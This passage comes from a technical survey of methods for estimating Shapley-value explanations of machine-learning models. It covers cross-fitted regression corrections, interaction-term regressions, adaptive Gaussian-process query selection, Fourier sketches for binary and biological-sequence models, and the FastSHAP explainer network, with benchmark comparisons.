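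If we query every coalition, the correction is exact for any surrogate, so RegressionMSR is consistent. With fewer queries, a good surrogate reduces the noise because RegressionMSR averages only residuals, whereas plain MSR averages whole values of f. If each query picks one of the game's six middle coalitions at random, the variance of a single query's estimate of φ_1 is 5.33 for plain MSR and 0.14 for RegressionMSR with this surrogate, so plain MSR would need about 38 times as many queries for the same precision.

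The correction works less well if the surrogate was trained on the coalitions used to correct it. In the extreme case, a tree ensemble fits every queried value exactly, so the residuals and the correction are all zero, even if the surrogate's predictions for unqueried coalitions are badly wrong.

RegressionMSR avoids this by cross-fitting. It splits the queries into, say, ten parts and fits ten surrogates, each to nine of the parts. It then corrects each surrogate with the part left out and averages the ten results, which makes the estimate unbiased. When all the queried coalitions are distinct, the correction needs another adjustment, because a surrogate tends to be less accurate on held-out coalitions than on those it was fitted to. The program therefore counts the residuals of the fitted coalitions exactly and uses the held-out residuals only to estimate those of coalitions it never queried.

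Witter and colleagues compared the method with and without cross-fitting on 112 combinations of a dataset and a rule for weighting coalitions. With trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of them, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. Fitting ten ensembles instead of one made the method 2.6 to 9.9 times slower, not counting query time.

With an additive surrogate and the Shapley-weighted regression, the correction without cross-fitting is exactly zero, and RegressionMSR is the same as Leverage SHAP. In KernelSHAP's fit to the game, for example, the errors over the coalitions that contain a given feature add up to 14 for every feature. Because these sums are equal, the residual's Shapley values, which the correction would add back, are all zero.

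For the cross-fitted version with k parts, Witter and colleagues prove that k²n/(εδ) queries are enough to keep the total squared error below ε times the weighted squared error of the worst surrogate, with probability 1 − δ. This error limit shrinks as the surrogates fit f better. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 80,000 queries with two parts and two million with ten. The tests used ten parts and far fewer queries, so the bound is a poor guide to how many parts to choose.

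Those tests covered eight datasets with 40 queries per feature. On average, the squared error of the cross-fitted tree version was about 3.4 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times smaller than KernelSHAP's and 11 times smaller than permutation sampling's. Compared with Leverage SHAP's, its error was 279 times smaller on a national health survey but 1.5 times larger on a real-estate dataset.

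The models being explained were random forests for the four larger datasets, which might favour a surrogate made of trees, and neural networks for the four smaller ones. The tree version's average error was 2.7 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's for the forests and 3.8 times smaller for the neural networks, so the gain doesn't depend on using trees to explain trees. The tree version does need enough queries to fit its trees, and at the smallest budgets it was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

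The correction itself also reduces error. In the benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues, with about 100 queries per feature, RegressionMSR's error was 1.4 to 12 times smaller than that of the same kind of trees without the correction.

### Adding interaction terms to the weighted regression

PolySHAP removes the error by changing how it fits the surrogate, so it needs no separate correction. As *PolySHAP* (2026) describes, it extends KernelSHAP's regression with interaction terms. Given a list of groups that includes every single feature, it chooses the coefficients α(T) to minimise

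Σ w(|S|) × [ f(S) − f(∅) − Σ α(T) over the listed T contained in S ]² over all S except the empty and full coalitions,

subject to Σ α(T) = f(all features) − f(∅).

The weights w are the same as in KernelSHAP. The Shapley values then follow by dividing each α(T) equally among the members of T.

With all coalitions queried, these are the exact Shapley values of f, whichever interactions are on the list. In the three-feature game:

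| Groups on the list | Fitted coefficients | Remaining weighted error | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 20.7 | 6, 4, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 12 | 1, −1, 2, 10 | 4 | 6, 4, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 23 | 1, −1, −1, 7, 3, 3 | 1 | 6, 4, 2 |

The Shapley values are right in every row, even though none of these surrogates matches f. For example, the second one predicts 10 for features 1 and 2 together, where the game's value is 6.

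Fumagalli and colleagues give a geometric proof. Each function on the coalitions is a point in a 2^n-dimensional space, with distance defined by the weights w. Fitting a surrogate means finding the point closest to f within a flat set of allowed functions. The additive functions that satisfy the constraint form one such set, and adding interaction terms gives a larger flat set that contains it.

When a lamp hangs above a table, the closest point on the table is directly below it. If a line is drawn on the table, the point on the line closest to that spot is also the one closest to the lamp. In the same way, the PolySHAP surrogate and f have the same closest additive function. By KernelSHAP's theorem, the coefficients of this additive function are the Shapley values of both the surrogate and f.

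The extra terms don't change the final answer when every coalition is available, but they help when only some are. The errors of a sampled regression come from the part of f that the surrogate leaves unexplained, and in the table the extra terms shrink that part from 20.7 to 1.

Including larger groups of features in the regression increases computing time. Solving a regression with K terms and m queries takes time proportional to K² × m. With n features, the number of groups of up to k features grows as n^k, so the time grows as n^(2k) × m. For 100 features, going from single features to all pairs raises the number of terms from 100 to 5,050 and multiplies the time by about 2,550. Adding all triples raises the number of terms to 166,750 and the time to nearly 2.8 million times that for single features. The regression also needs at least as many queries as terms to determine every term. Fumagalli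 and colleagues report third-order results only for the models with at most 30 features.

### Keeping only the odd interactions that matter

A user of PolySHAP doesn't have to list every group up to some order, since any list that includes the single features gives a consistent estimator. OddSHAP uses this freedom to build a short list. It leaves out even-sized groups, which have no effect on Shapley values in the Fourier basis, and uses trees to decide which odd-sized groups to include. The steps are:

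1. Query f on m coalitions in complementary pairs, with every coalition size equally likely.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs.
3. If m is less than 10n, stop and return the trees' Shapley values from TreeSHAP.
4. Otherwise, use ProxySPEX to extract the trees' Fourier coefficients, and select the odd-sized interactions with the largest ones. Choose enough of them to bring the total number of terms, including the n single features, to m/10.
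5. For each pair, compute the odd part of f. Fit the chosen parity functions to these values with KernelSHAP's weights, constraining the coefficients to sum to −[f(all features) − f(∅)]/2.
6. Convert the fitted coefficients to Shapley values with the Fourier formula.

For 100 features and 10,000 queries, the regression has 1,000 terms, 100 for single features and 900 for interactions. The trees have to select those 900 from a much larger set, which includes 161,700 possible triples. With fewer than 1,000 queries, OddSHAP returns uncorrected tree values, which have the bias described above.

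The regression in step 5 makes OddSHAP consistent. In the three-feature game, keeping the single-feature Fourier coefficients and dropping the three-way interaction gives estimates of 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5. OddSHAP would instead refit the single-feature coefficients without the three-way term and get −3, −2 and −1, which convert to the exact values of 6, 4 and 2. If the trees miss an important interaction, for example because it has no hierarchy, the estimate is noisier but still converges.

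Each parity function is either purely odd or purely even, so the even part can be left out by dropping terms. PolySHAP can't do this because a Möbius function is usually a mixture of the two. Leaving out the even part also depends on pairing the coalitions. When Fumagalli and colleagues used only the odd terms with unpaired coalitions, the result was the least accurate of the four variants they compared, presumably because the even part of f then acts as noise.

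Fumagalli and colleagues measured what the interactions add by comparing OddSHAP with Leverage SHAP, the same regression without them. At 10,000 queries and about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's mean squared error was at least 6 times smaller on every model compared and 62 times smaller on the breast-cancer model. They left out the real-estate model, where the improvement was too large for the chart. For the film-review model with 14 tokens, 10,000 queries cover 61% of all coalitions, so that result is weak evidence about long inputs.

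Adding terms improves accuracy only up to a point. *PolySHAP* reports that adding any number of interactions improves the approximation, but OddSHAP became less accurate when the number of terms rose to half the number of queries. At that point the regression has as many unknowns as pairs, so it can fit the sampled values almost perfectly and still predict the others poorly. The m/10 rule leaves five pairs for each term. The tree settings mattered less, as long as the trees could reach a depth of at least 5.

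Under this rule, the regression time is proportional to the number of pairs times the square of the number of terms, or m/2 × (m/10)². It therefore grows with the cube of m, so doubling the number of queries makes the regression take eight times as long. Above 10,000 queries, the regression took up nearly all of OddSHAP's own running time. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms for large budgets. The extra time hardly matters when each query is slow. Even at a simulated one millisecond per query, it did not change which method was most accurate for a given total time.

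### Letting earlier outputs guide the next query

All the estimators so far choose coalitions by a rule that is fixed in advance and depends only on a coalition's size. If only 5 of 100 features affect the output, most queries will differ mainly in features that don't matter. An adaptive method can detect this and concentrate on those five.

Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, built such a method around a Gaussian process. The process starts from an assumption about how similar the outputs of any two coalitions are likely to be:

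correlation of f(S) and f(S′) = the product of β_j over all features j that are in one coalition but not the other

Each β_j lies between 0 and 1, and the method estimates it from the outputs so far. A feature that hardly matters has a β_j near 1. If β_j is 0.9 for one feature and 0.3 for another, two coalitions that differ in only those two features have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Given some queried values, the Gaussian process predicts the value of every other coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Shapley values are weighted sums of the values of f, so the process also gives an estimate of each Shapley value and a covariance matrix of the estimates' errors. These estimates are consistent without any correction, because the process passes through every queried value and so reproduces f once every coalition has been queried.

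ShaplEIG repeats three steps:

1. For each candidate coalition, calculate the expected information gain, which is how much querying it should reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together.
2. Query the coalition with the largest gain.
3. Estimate the β_j again with the new output included.

Calculating the gain directly would need a matrix with a row and a column for each of the 2^n coalitions. Rundel and colleagues use the product form of the correlation to make the amount of computation polynomial in n and the number of queries.

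Earlier outputs influence ShaplEIG's next choice of coalition only through the β_j, because the uncertainty in a Gaussian process depends on the β_j and on which coalitions the user has queried, but not directly on the outputs. If ShaplEIG never re-estimated the β_j, it could choose all its coalitions before making any queries.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features and up to 512 queries. In many of them, each query required heavy computation, such as retraining a model on a subset of its data to measure how much each part of the data contributes. ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR nearly everywhere. In the few exceptions, it fell behind only slightly and over a short range of query counts.

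They also ran the same Gaussian process with other rules for choosing coalitions, to separate the benefit of the process from that of the choice. Leverage-score sampling sometimes came close to ShaplEIG but was less accurate overall. On the largest tasks, choosing by information gain began to help only after about 100 queries. Querying the coalition with the most uncertain output was often worse than choosing at random. That rule uses queries on coalitions whose values may have little effect on any Shapley value.

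ShaplEIG's drawback is the time it takes apart from the queries. Estimating the β_j took up to about two minutes each time for tasks with at most 16 features, and up to about 25 minutes for larger ones, so the method makes sense only when queries are very slow.

### Making adaptive queries affordable

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) removes most of this overhead by modelling only the odd part of f. It queries coalitions in complementary pairs and turns each pair into one odd value. The paper proves that, for given β_j, this produces exactly the same Shapley estimates, uncertainties and information gains as modelling all of f with the same pairs. Halving the number of observations can make the process's slowest matrix step up to eight times faster, because the time for that step is proportional to the cube of that number.

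ShapleyOG also estimates the β_j only when the number of queries reaches a power of two. Between those points it updates the information gains instead of computing them from scratch. On the larger tasks, this sparser schedule saved the most time.

Rewriting the Shapley weights reduces the computation further. Averaging over all orders of arrival is the same as drawing a number τ between 0 and 1, including each other feature with probability τ, and averaging over τ. Because the correlation is a product over features, the average over coalitions for a fixed τ is also a product, with one factor per feature. This product is a polynomial in τ, and a weighted sum over n/2 suitable values of τ gives its integral exactly. The covariances between Shapley values need the same calculation with two such numbers.

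Far fewer values of τ are often enough. On a task with 1,024 features, eight values gave the covariances to machine precision and cut the time for this part from 12 minutes to 14 seconds per run. ShaplEIG's method for computing them had not finished once after 24 hours.

Together, these changes made ShapleyOG's overhead 233 to 1,634 times smaller than ShaplEIG's across 15 tasks with up to 2,048 queries. For a crime-prediction model with 101 features, the overhead fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. Accuracy stayed about the same on average, though ShapleyOG's error on individual tasks ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 times ShaplEIG's.

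The main tests used 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features and included OddSHAP, which the ShaplEIG tests did not include. Across the 14 tasks that allowed the full range of budgets, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries. It needed up to about half as many queries as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long each query takes. At 0.01 seconds per query, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every other method for the same total time. With 8,192 queries on the larger tasks, ShapleyOG's overhead was about 15 minutes. The queries take another 14 minutes at 0.1 seconds each, but under a minute and a half at 0.01 seconds.

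These totals assume that the queries run one after another. ShapleyOG's choices don't depend on new outputs until it next estimates the β_j, so a user could select hundreds of pairs ahead of time and query them in parallel. But running queries in parallel makes the overhead a larger share of the total time. If 100 one-second queries run at once, they average 0.01 seconds each, and at that query time OddSHAP was faster. Adaptive choice is therefore more likely to save money than time for a language model behind a commercial interface that accepts many requests at once.

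The results also differ by task. On the five tasks with 64 or more features, all of them tabular, ShapleyOG ranked first on average at every budget. On short film reviews, its average rank was 2.9 with 256 queries and improved to 1.7 with 8,192, which is half of the possible coalitions for a 14-token review. On a forest-fire dataset with 13 features, its average rank was never better than 3.1. Rundel and colleagues don't know which properties of a task make the non-adaptive methods better. The image and language tasks had at most 16 features, so the tests don't show whether adaptive choice helps with a prompt of several hundred words.

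## One Fourier sketch that serves every input

The estimators described so far explain one input at a time. Each new input has a different value function f, so it needs new queries. For thousands of inputs, it can take fewer queries to build one sketch, a compact approximation of the whole model, and compute every input's Shapley values from it without running the model again.

Two methods published at NeurIPS 2025 do this with Fourier coefficients. FourierSHAP, from Gorji and colleagues, handles models with binary features. SHAP zero, from Tsui and colleagues, handles sequences such as DNA and proteins.

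### Two Fourier transforms of the same model

SPEX and ProxySPEX expand f(S), a function of the mask. Their coefficients describe how the model's output changes when words are removed from one review, so they don't apply to a review with different words.

A sketch expands the model itself, as a function of its input. Suppose that each of the n features is 0 or 1. The model h can then be written as:

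h(x) = Σ c(T) Ψ_T(x) over all groups T

Here Ψ_T(x) is 1 if an even number of the features in T equal 1, and −1 if an odd number do. The coefficients c(T) don't depend on the input being explained, so one set serves every input.

To see how the two transforms are related, take an input x* and a fixed baseline z. Masking feature j replaces its value in x* with its value in z. This changes nothing if the two values are equal, so only the set D of features on which x* and z differ matters. Starting from z, each feature of D that a coalition keeps flips the sign of Ψ_T if it belongs to T. As a function of the coalition S, Ψ_T therefore becomes:

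Ψ_T(z) × (−1)^|S∩T∩D|

This is the parity function of the smaller group T∩D, multiplied by 1 or −1. The mask coefficient F(R) is the sum of c(T)Ψ_T(z) over all T whose overlap with D is R. The c(T) therefore determine the mask coefficients for every input and baseline. They can't be recovered from the mask coefficients of a single input, because each of those is a signed sum of many c(T).

### A closed form for binary features

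The Shapley values of one term now follow from the Fourier formula given earlier. If T∩D has k features, each of them receives −2Ψ_T(z)/k when k is odd and nothing when k is even. For a feature i in D, adding up the terms gives:

φ_i = −2 Σ c(T)Ψ_T(z)/|T∩D| over all T containing i for which |T∩D| is odd

A feature outside D has a Shapley value of zero. With several background rows, the user applies the formula to each row and averages the results. Gorji and colleagues derive the same formula in a longer proof, by counting how many terms cancel in the sum over all coalitions.

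For example, take the model h(x) = 5Ψ_{1,3}(x) − 3Ψ_{2}(x) with four features and a baseline of all zeros, where h is 2:

| Input | Differs from the baseline in | Shapley values | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 | −10, 6, 0, 0 | −4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, −10, 0 | −10 |

The same two coefficients explain all three inputs. The pair {1,3} contributes to the first and third inputs despite its even size, because each of those inputs differs from the baseline in only one member of the pair. OddSHAP can discard even-sized groups because it works over the masks of one input, but a sketch of the whole model has to keep them.

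The calculation takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of background rows times the number of coefficients, s. With 40 features, 100 rows and 1,000 coefficients, that is about four million simple operations, none of which runs the model. With its default settings, KernelSHAP would query up to 2,128 coalitions for each input, which would require up to 212,800 model runs with 100 background rows.

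For tree ensembles whose structure is known, the recursion described earlier computes the coefficients exactly. For a black box, Gorji and colleagues use a sparse Fourier algorithm that Amrollahi and colleagues published in 2019. The algorithm needs on the order of n × s model runs, and the mean squared error of its sketch is within a constant factor of the lowest possible with s coefficients.

### How fast and accurate FourierSHAP is

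Gorji and colleagues tested the black-box version on four models:

| Dataset | Binary features | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea: brightness of a fluorescent protein | 13 | Neural network |
| SGEMM: running time of a matrix-multiplication program | 40 | Neural network |
| GB1: fitness of an antibody-binding protein | 80 | Random forest |
| avGFP: brightness of green fluorescent protein | 236 | Boosted trees |

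FourierSHAP was 10 to 10,000 times faster than Covert and Lee's version of KernelSHAP. On the two neural networks, it was more accurate and 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLift, a method that uses a network's internal activations. The closest competitor was FastSHAP, which trains a second network to output Shapley values, but FourierSHAP was more accurate at similar speeds on three of the four models.

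A user can trade accuracy for speed by keeping fewer coefficients. Gorji and colleagues dropped all coefficients below a threshold, which they varied from 0.0001 to 0.05. Keeping more coefficients brought the Shapley values closer to the reference values but slowed the calculation. With enough coefficients, the sketch matched the two tree models perfectly, though deeper trees needed more.

In a separate test on random forests, they kept the largest coefficients, which together held at least 99.95% of the total squared weight. The resulting Shapley values had an R² of at least 0.99 against the exact values from TreeSHAP. (This R² compares two sets of Shapley values, so it isn't the faithfulness measure used above.)

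The absolute times for SGEMM show what the speed-ups mean in practice:

| Inputs explained | Background rows | KernelSHAP | FourierSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 35 s | 14 ms |
| 100 | 400 | 133 s | 57 ms |
| 400 | 100 | 69 s | 53 ms |
| 400 | 400 | 265 s | 213 ms |

FourierSHAP's times are roughly proportional to both the number of inputs and the number of rows, so they must exclude the one-time transform, which would add a fixed amount of time. KernelSHAP's default settings also use more queries than many users need. On GB1, the default took 19.5 seconds and had an R² of 0.999 against a run with ten times as many samples. With a tenth of the default samples, KernelSHAP took 5.4 seconds and had an R² of 0.991. For a user satisfied with that accuracy, FourierSHAP's speed-up is about 3.6 times smaller, but still large once the sketch exists.

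The reference values came from converged KernelSHAP runs, so they are estimates too. For Entacmaea, which has only 8,192 possible inputs, Gorji and colleagues also used the full Shapley formula to compute exact values for ten inputs, and both methods reproduced them.

When the model is a known tree ensemble, FourierSHAP competes with TreeSHAP. On forests of 20 trees with depths from 3 to 8, FourierSHAP was about ten or more times faster at every depth on the Entacmaea and SGEMM datasets, but its advantage shrank on GB1 and avGFP as the trees got deeper. This is consistent with the limit of 4^d Fourier coefficients for a tree of depth d, under which 20 trees of depth 8 can have up to 1.3 million.

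Because the sketch describes the model and not its Shapley values, a user can also change the background dataset without building a new sketch. FastSHAP requires training a new network for each background.

### Sketching a model of DNA or proteins

DNA has four letters and proteins have twenty, so parity functions aren't enough. SHAP zero uses the Fourier basis for an alphabet of q letters, numbered from 0 to q − 1. Each basis function has a label y, which assigns a number from 0 to q − 1 to every position. Its value on a sequence x is:

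ω^(x_1y_1 + … + x_ny_n), where ω = e^(2πi/q)

The i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. A position with y_j = 0 has no effect on the function, so the order of a term is the number of positions with non-zero y_j. With two letters, ω is −1 and the functions are the parity functions. With four letters, ω is i, so every function takes values among 1, i, −1 and −i.

SHAP zero searches for large coefficients much as SPEX does, but with q^b buckets instead of 2^b. It identifies the coefficient in a bucket by shifting letters instead of switching features between kept and absent. Shifting the letter at position j one step along the alphabet, with the last letter wrapping around to the first, multiplies the coefficient with label y by ω^y_j. If a bucket has one coefficient and no noise, dividing its new value by its old one gives y_j. Shifting each of the n positions separately gives the whole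 label. With noise, SHAP zero uses several times as many shifts, chosen at random.

Tsui and colleagues state that finding s coefficients takes on the order of s × n² model runs. In their experiments, the number was:

q^b × 3 × 3 × (n + 1)

The first 3 is the number of independent sets of buckets, and the second is the number of repetitions of the shifts. With b = 7, this gives 4.0 million runs for DNA sequences of length 26 and 6.0 million for length 40. The paper's discussion assigns these two totals to the wrong models.

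### From the sketch to Shapley values and interactions

SHAP zero averages the model's output over every way of filling the absent positions, with all letters equally likely. Computing this average from the sketch requires no further model runs.

The conversion has two steps. The first computes Möbius coefficients around the sequence to be explained. Each coefficient measures the effect of putting particular new letters at particular positions, beyond the effects of making only some of those changes. The second step averages over the new letters to get the ordinary Möbius coefficients a(T). Dividing each a(T) equally among the positions in T gives the Shapley values. The conversion takes time proportional to s²(2q)^ℓ, where ℓ is the highest order in the sketch, regardless of the sequence's length.

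The calculation is shorter with the uniform average. Every basis function averages to zero over the letters of any position where y_j is non-zero, so it behaves like a Möbius function, as the terms in Morales's expansion do. Each such position receives an equal share of the term's value at x, so one pass over the s coefficients gives all the Shapley values.

SHAP zero also computes Faith-Shap interactions. If f has no interactions above the chosen order, the surrogate that Faith-Shap fits can match f exactly, and the Faith-Shap interactions equal the Möbius coefficients a(T). SHAP zero sets the order to the highest one in its sketch, so the sketch always meets this condition, but the model may not, because it may have higher-order interactions that the sketch missed.

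### What SHAP zero found in three biological models

TIGER is the model of guide RNAs mentioned earlier. inDelphi predicts how a cell repairs DNA after the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 cuts it. Tranception is a protein language model with 700 million parameters. Tsui and colleagues used it to predict the fitness of variants of green fluorescent protein, varying ten positions and keeping the rest of the protein fixed.

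| | TIGER | inDelphi | Tranception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions × letters | 26 × 4 | 40 × 4 | 10 × 20 |
| Model runs for the sketch | 4.0 million | 6.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Sequences explained | 1,038 | 134 | 200 |
| Faithfulness (R²) of the sketch to the model | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with KernelSHAP | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SHAP zero, time per sequence | 6.5 s | 40 min | 5.2 min |
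| KernelSHAP, time per sequence | 109 s | 55 min | 17.7 min |
| SHAP-IQ, time per sequence | 2 hours | 37 hours | 38 min |

SHAP zero's times include each sequence's share of the time taken to compute the sketch. On inDelphi, SHAP zero is only slightly faster than KernelSHAP because that time is divided among only 134 sequences. SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions by sampling, was so slow that Tsui and colleagues ran it on only eight sequences for TIGER and four for inDelphi.

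The interactions for inDelphi match a known repair mechanism. When the same short motif occurs on both sides of a cut, the cell can align the two copies and delete one along with the letters in between. Cas9 cuts between positions 20 and 21. If GC occurs at positions 17–18 and again at 21–22, the repair deletes four letters. This shifts the reading frame, because cells read genes three letters at a time. SHAP zero gave the letters in the two GC copies a positive joint effect on the predicted frequency of frame shifts. If TC occurs at positions 18–19 and 21–22, the repair deletes three letters and the frame stays intact. SHAP zero gave the letters in the two TC copies a strong negative joint effect.

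SHAP-IQ couldn't have reported these four-way interactions, because the computation required limited it to groups of three. Where both methods reported the same interactions, their values had correlations of 0.79 for TIGER, 0.74 for inDelphi and 0.61 for Tranception. Some disagreement is expected even from perfect estimates, because third-order Faith-Shap has to spread four-way effects over smaller groups, while SHAP zero reports them separately. SHAP-IQ was also noisy for TIGER and inDelphi, because Tsui and colleagues considered a number of queries sufficient once its results had an R² above 0.6 against those from its largest run.

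They also used the sketches to predict held-out data. TIGER's sketch had a correlation of 0.58 with experimental guide scores, compared with 0.44 for a linear model and 0.48 for a model with pairwise interactions. They take this as a sign that the sketch captures higher-order interactions. That may be so, but the sketch also had the advantage of learning from millions of TIGER's predictions, while the two simpler models learned from TIGER's training data.

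### Why agreement with KernelSHAP is weak evidence

None of the three experiments compares SHAP zero with exact Shapley values, which would take about 10^10 years each to compute for inDelphi. KernelSHAP is a reasonable substitute, but estimates that correlate highly with it can still have large errors.

The two methods estimate different quantities because KernelSHAP filled the absent positions from real sequences, while SHAP zero used all letters equally often. For Tranception, the real sequences were 79 laboratory variants that contained only a few of the possible amino acids at the varied positions. KernelSHAP gave a positive value to only ten of the 200 combinations of position and amino acid, and SHAP zero gave positive values to many more. For example, isoleucine at position 4 never had a positive value in KernelSHAP, but its positive values in SHAP zero averaged 0.060.

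The two sets of values can disagree in this way and still have a correlation of 0.97 because a constant shift doesn't change the correlation. A biologist could use either set to rank amino acids. But the two sets would give different answers about whether an amino acid raises or lowers the predicted fitness, so a biologist with that question would first have to decide what to compare the amino acid with.

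The sketch's faithfulness to the model is a more direct test, and it varies widely. TIGER's sketch misses 45% of the variation in the model's output. Its Shapley values can still correlate well with KernelSHAP's if it captures the main effects of single letters, but its list of interactions is probably far from complete. Tranception's sketch is much more faithful, although it covers only ten positions.

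A user who has a sketch can average over real sequences by filling the absent positions from them and evaluating the sketch instead of the model, much as FourierSHAP does for binary features. But the search would still select coefficients for their accuracy on uniformly random sequences, and changing that would require a new algorithm. Tsui and colleagues therefore seem only partly right that averaging over real sequences would require new sparse Fourier algorithms.

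### Numerical features and an earlier sketch

A Fourier sketch needs features with a limited number of values. Features such as age or income must first be divided into ranges, and FourierSHAP then needs a yes-or-no column for each range. For a tree, the natural choice is one column per threshold, such as "over 40" and "over 60". This preserves the tree exactly but can require as many columns as the tree has splits. Each column then gets its own Shapley value, and the values for the age columns don't in general add up to the Shapley value of age. Masking can also create impossible inputs, such as a person who is over 60 but not over 40.

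Gorji and colleagues suggest a Fourier basis with one value per range as a better solution for trees, but leave its closed form to future work. For neural networks, it is unclear how many ranges are enough, because no general result bounds how quickly the output can change between nearby values.

An earlier kind of sketch avoids this problem. *PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) represents the model as a sum of functions f_u, each of which depends on one small group u of features. It fits a regression tree to each function, so numerical features need no preparation. If the features are independent, each f_u averages to zero over any of its features. The Shapley value of feature j is therefore the sum of f_u(x)/|u| over the groups u that contain j, the same equal split as in SHAP zero.

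PDD-SHAP, using pairs of features, took 6.2 seconds to produce 1,000 explanations of a model trained on the Adult census dataset, including the time to train the sketch. KernelSHAP took 1,061 seconds, and a version of permutation sampling took 67 seconds. With groups of up to four features, PDD-SHAP took 85 seconds, longer than permutation sampling. It fits a function for every group up to the chosen size, so the computation grows quickly with the number of features, whereas a sparse Fourier search looks only for the groups that matter. Gevaert and Saeys published running times but no measure of accuracy, so it is unclear how much accuracy the faster versions lose.

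### Inputs that never occur

A sparse Fourier algorithm minimises the average error over all possible inputs, most of which may be meaningless. The GB1 dataset is an extreme case. It contains variants of a protein that differ at four positions, and with 20 amino acids there are 160,000 possible variants. Coding each amino acid at each position as a separate yes-or-no column gives 80 columns and about 10^24 possible inputs. A random input has about ten amino acids at each position instead of one.

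Computing Shapley values also requires the model's output on some impossible inputs, since masking can leave a position with two amino acids or none. But these inputs are much closer to real proteins than random inputs are. This difference does no harm if the sketch matches the model perfectly, as it can for GB1's random forest. An approximate sketch, however, may use its limited number of coefficients to fit the model's behaviour on random inputs that are far from any real protein.

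SHAP zero has a milder version of this problem, because any string of letters is a possible sequence. A random sequence for Tranception differs from the natural protein at 9.5 of the ten positions on average. Tsui and colleagues explained sequences with at most five changes, so a high average R² over random sequences is weak evidence of accuracy on the sequences they explained.

### Models that are sparse only around each input

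A model can have a simple explanation for each input but no compact sketch for all inputs. For example, a model might use ten binary features to encode a number from 0 to 1,023, then output the value of the feature with that number among 1,024 others. If an input and its baseline agree on the first ten features, masking can change the output through only one feature, so the function over masks has at most two non-zero Fourier coefficients.

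The function over inputs has 1,048,577 nonzero Fourier coefficients. All but the constant are the same size, so the best global sketch with 1,000 coefficients would capture about 0.1% of the variation, which is too little to be useful. SPEX could still explain this input easily.

It is an open question how often real models behave like this. *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models* (Tsui and Aghazadeh, 2024) examines ESM2, another protein language model, in 228 experiments on three proteins and cautions that sparsity may not always be present. Tsui and colleagues respond that more model runs can compensate for a less sparse model. That is true in principle, but the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, and capturing everything in the example above would take over a million coefficients.

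### Prospects for large language models

The experiments with FourierSHAP and SHAP zero don't include a large language model for ordinary text. The closest model is Tranception, and its inputs had only ten variable positions.

SHAP zero looks impractical for free text. With a typical vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, even its smallest useful setting, b = 1, would require about 45 million model runs, and nearly all of the prompts would be random strings of tokens. The important interactions also depend on what a text is about, so a language model is probably sparse around each input but not globally.

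A fixed prompt with a few variable parts is more promising, and closer to the Tranception experiment. For example, a company might want to know how ten details of a loan application, each with four possible values, affect a language model's recommendation. There are about a million possible applications, and SHAP zero with b = 4 would run the model on about 25,000 of them to build the sketch. If the sketch had a high R² on realistic applications, the company could use it to explain any of the million. A company with only a few dozen applications to explain would do better to query the model separately for each one.

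## Explainer networks that predict Shapley values in one pass

An explainer network is a neural network that takes an input and outputs the Shapley values of all its features in one pass. The user trains it once, and each later explanation takes little compute. Unlike a Fourier sketch, it doesn't need features with few possible values or a model that is sparse over all its inputs.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains an explainer without using true Shapley values as targets, since calculating them for many inputs would take too much computation.

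### Training without true Shapley values

FastSHAP starts from the KernelSHAP regression, whose solution for one input is exactly that input's Shapley values. Instead of solving the regression again for every input, it trains one network to minimise the same error averaged over all inputs. If f_x is the value function of input x and φ̂_i(x) is the network's output for feature i, the loss is:

L = average over x and S of [ f_x(S) − f_x(∅) − Σ φ̂_i(x) over i in S ]²

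The coalitions S come from KernelSHAP's sampling distribution. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input from the training data and a random coalition S.
2. Query f_x(S).
3. Run the explainer on x and add up its outputs for the features in S.
4. Adjust the explainer's weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

During training, an input may get far too few queries to estimate its Shapley values well from those queries alone. Training still works because similar inputs tend to have similar Shapley values, so querying the model on one input also improves the estimates for others. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a flexible enough network, the explainer would output exact Shapley values for almost every input.

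This result requires completeness, which FastSHAP enforces by dividing any shortfall equally among the features:

corrected φ̂_i = φ̂_i + [ f(all features) − f(∅) − Σ φ̂_j over all j ]/n

In the three-feature game, estimates of (5, 5, 1) sum to 11 instead of 12, so the correction adds 1/3 to each. This reduces the total squared error from 3 to 2.67. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases this error.

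The correction is needed because minimising the loss without the constraint gives the wrong values. In the game, it gives (3.2, 1.2, −0.8), which sums to 3.6 instead of 12. Adding an equal share of the shortfall, 2.8, to each value gives exactly (6, 4, 2). The constraint shifts all values equally in any game, so in theory correcting the outputs after training is enough. In practice, also correcting them during training helps. On census data, the average distance from the reference values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it applied both during and after training.

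A single input and coalition give a noisy estimate of how to adjust the weights. FastSHAP therefore averages each adjustment over a batch of inputs, several coalitions per input and all the classes a classifier can output. It also queries coalitions in complementary pairs, which improved accuracy on all four tabular datasets tested. Using b inputs with m coalitions each reduces the variance of the adjustment by less than the factor of b × m that Jethani and colleagues state, because more coalitions of the same input cannot average out the differences between inputs.

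### A second network for masked inputs

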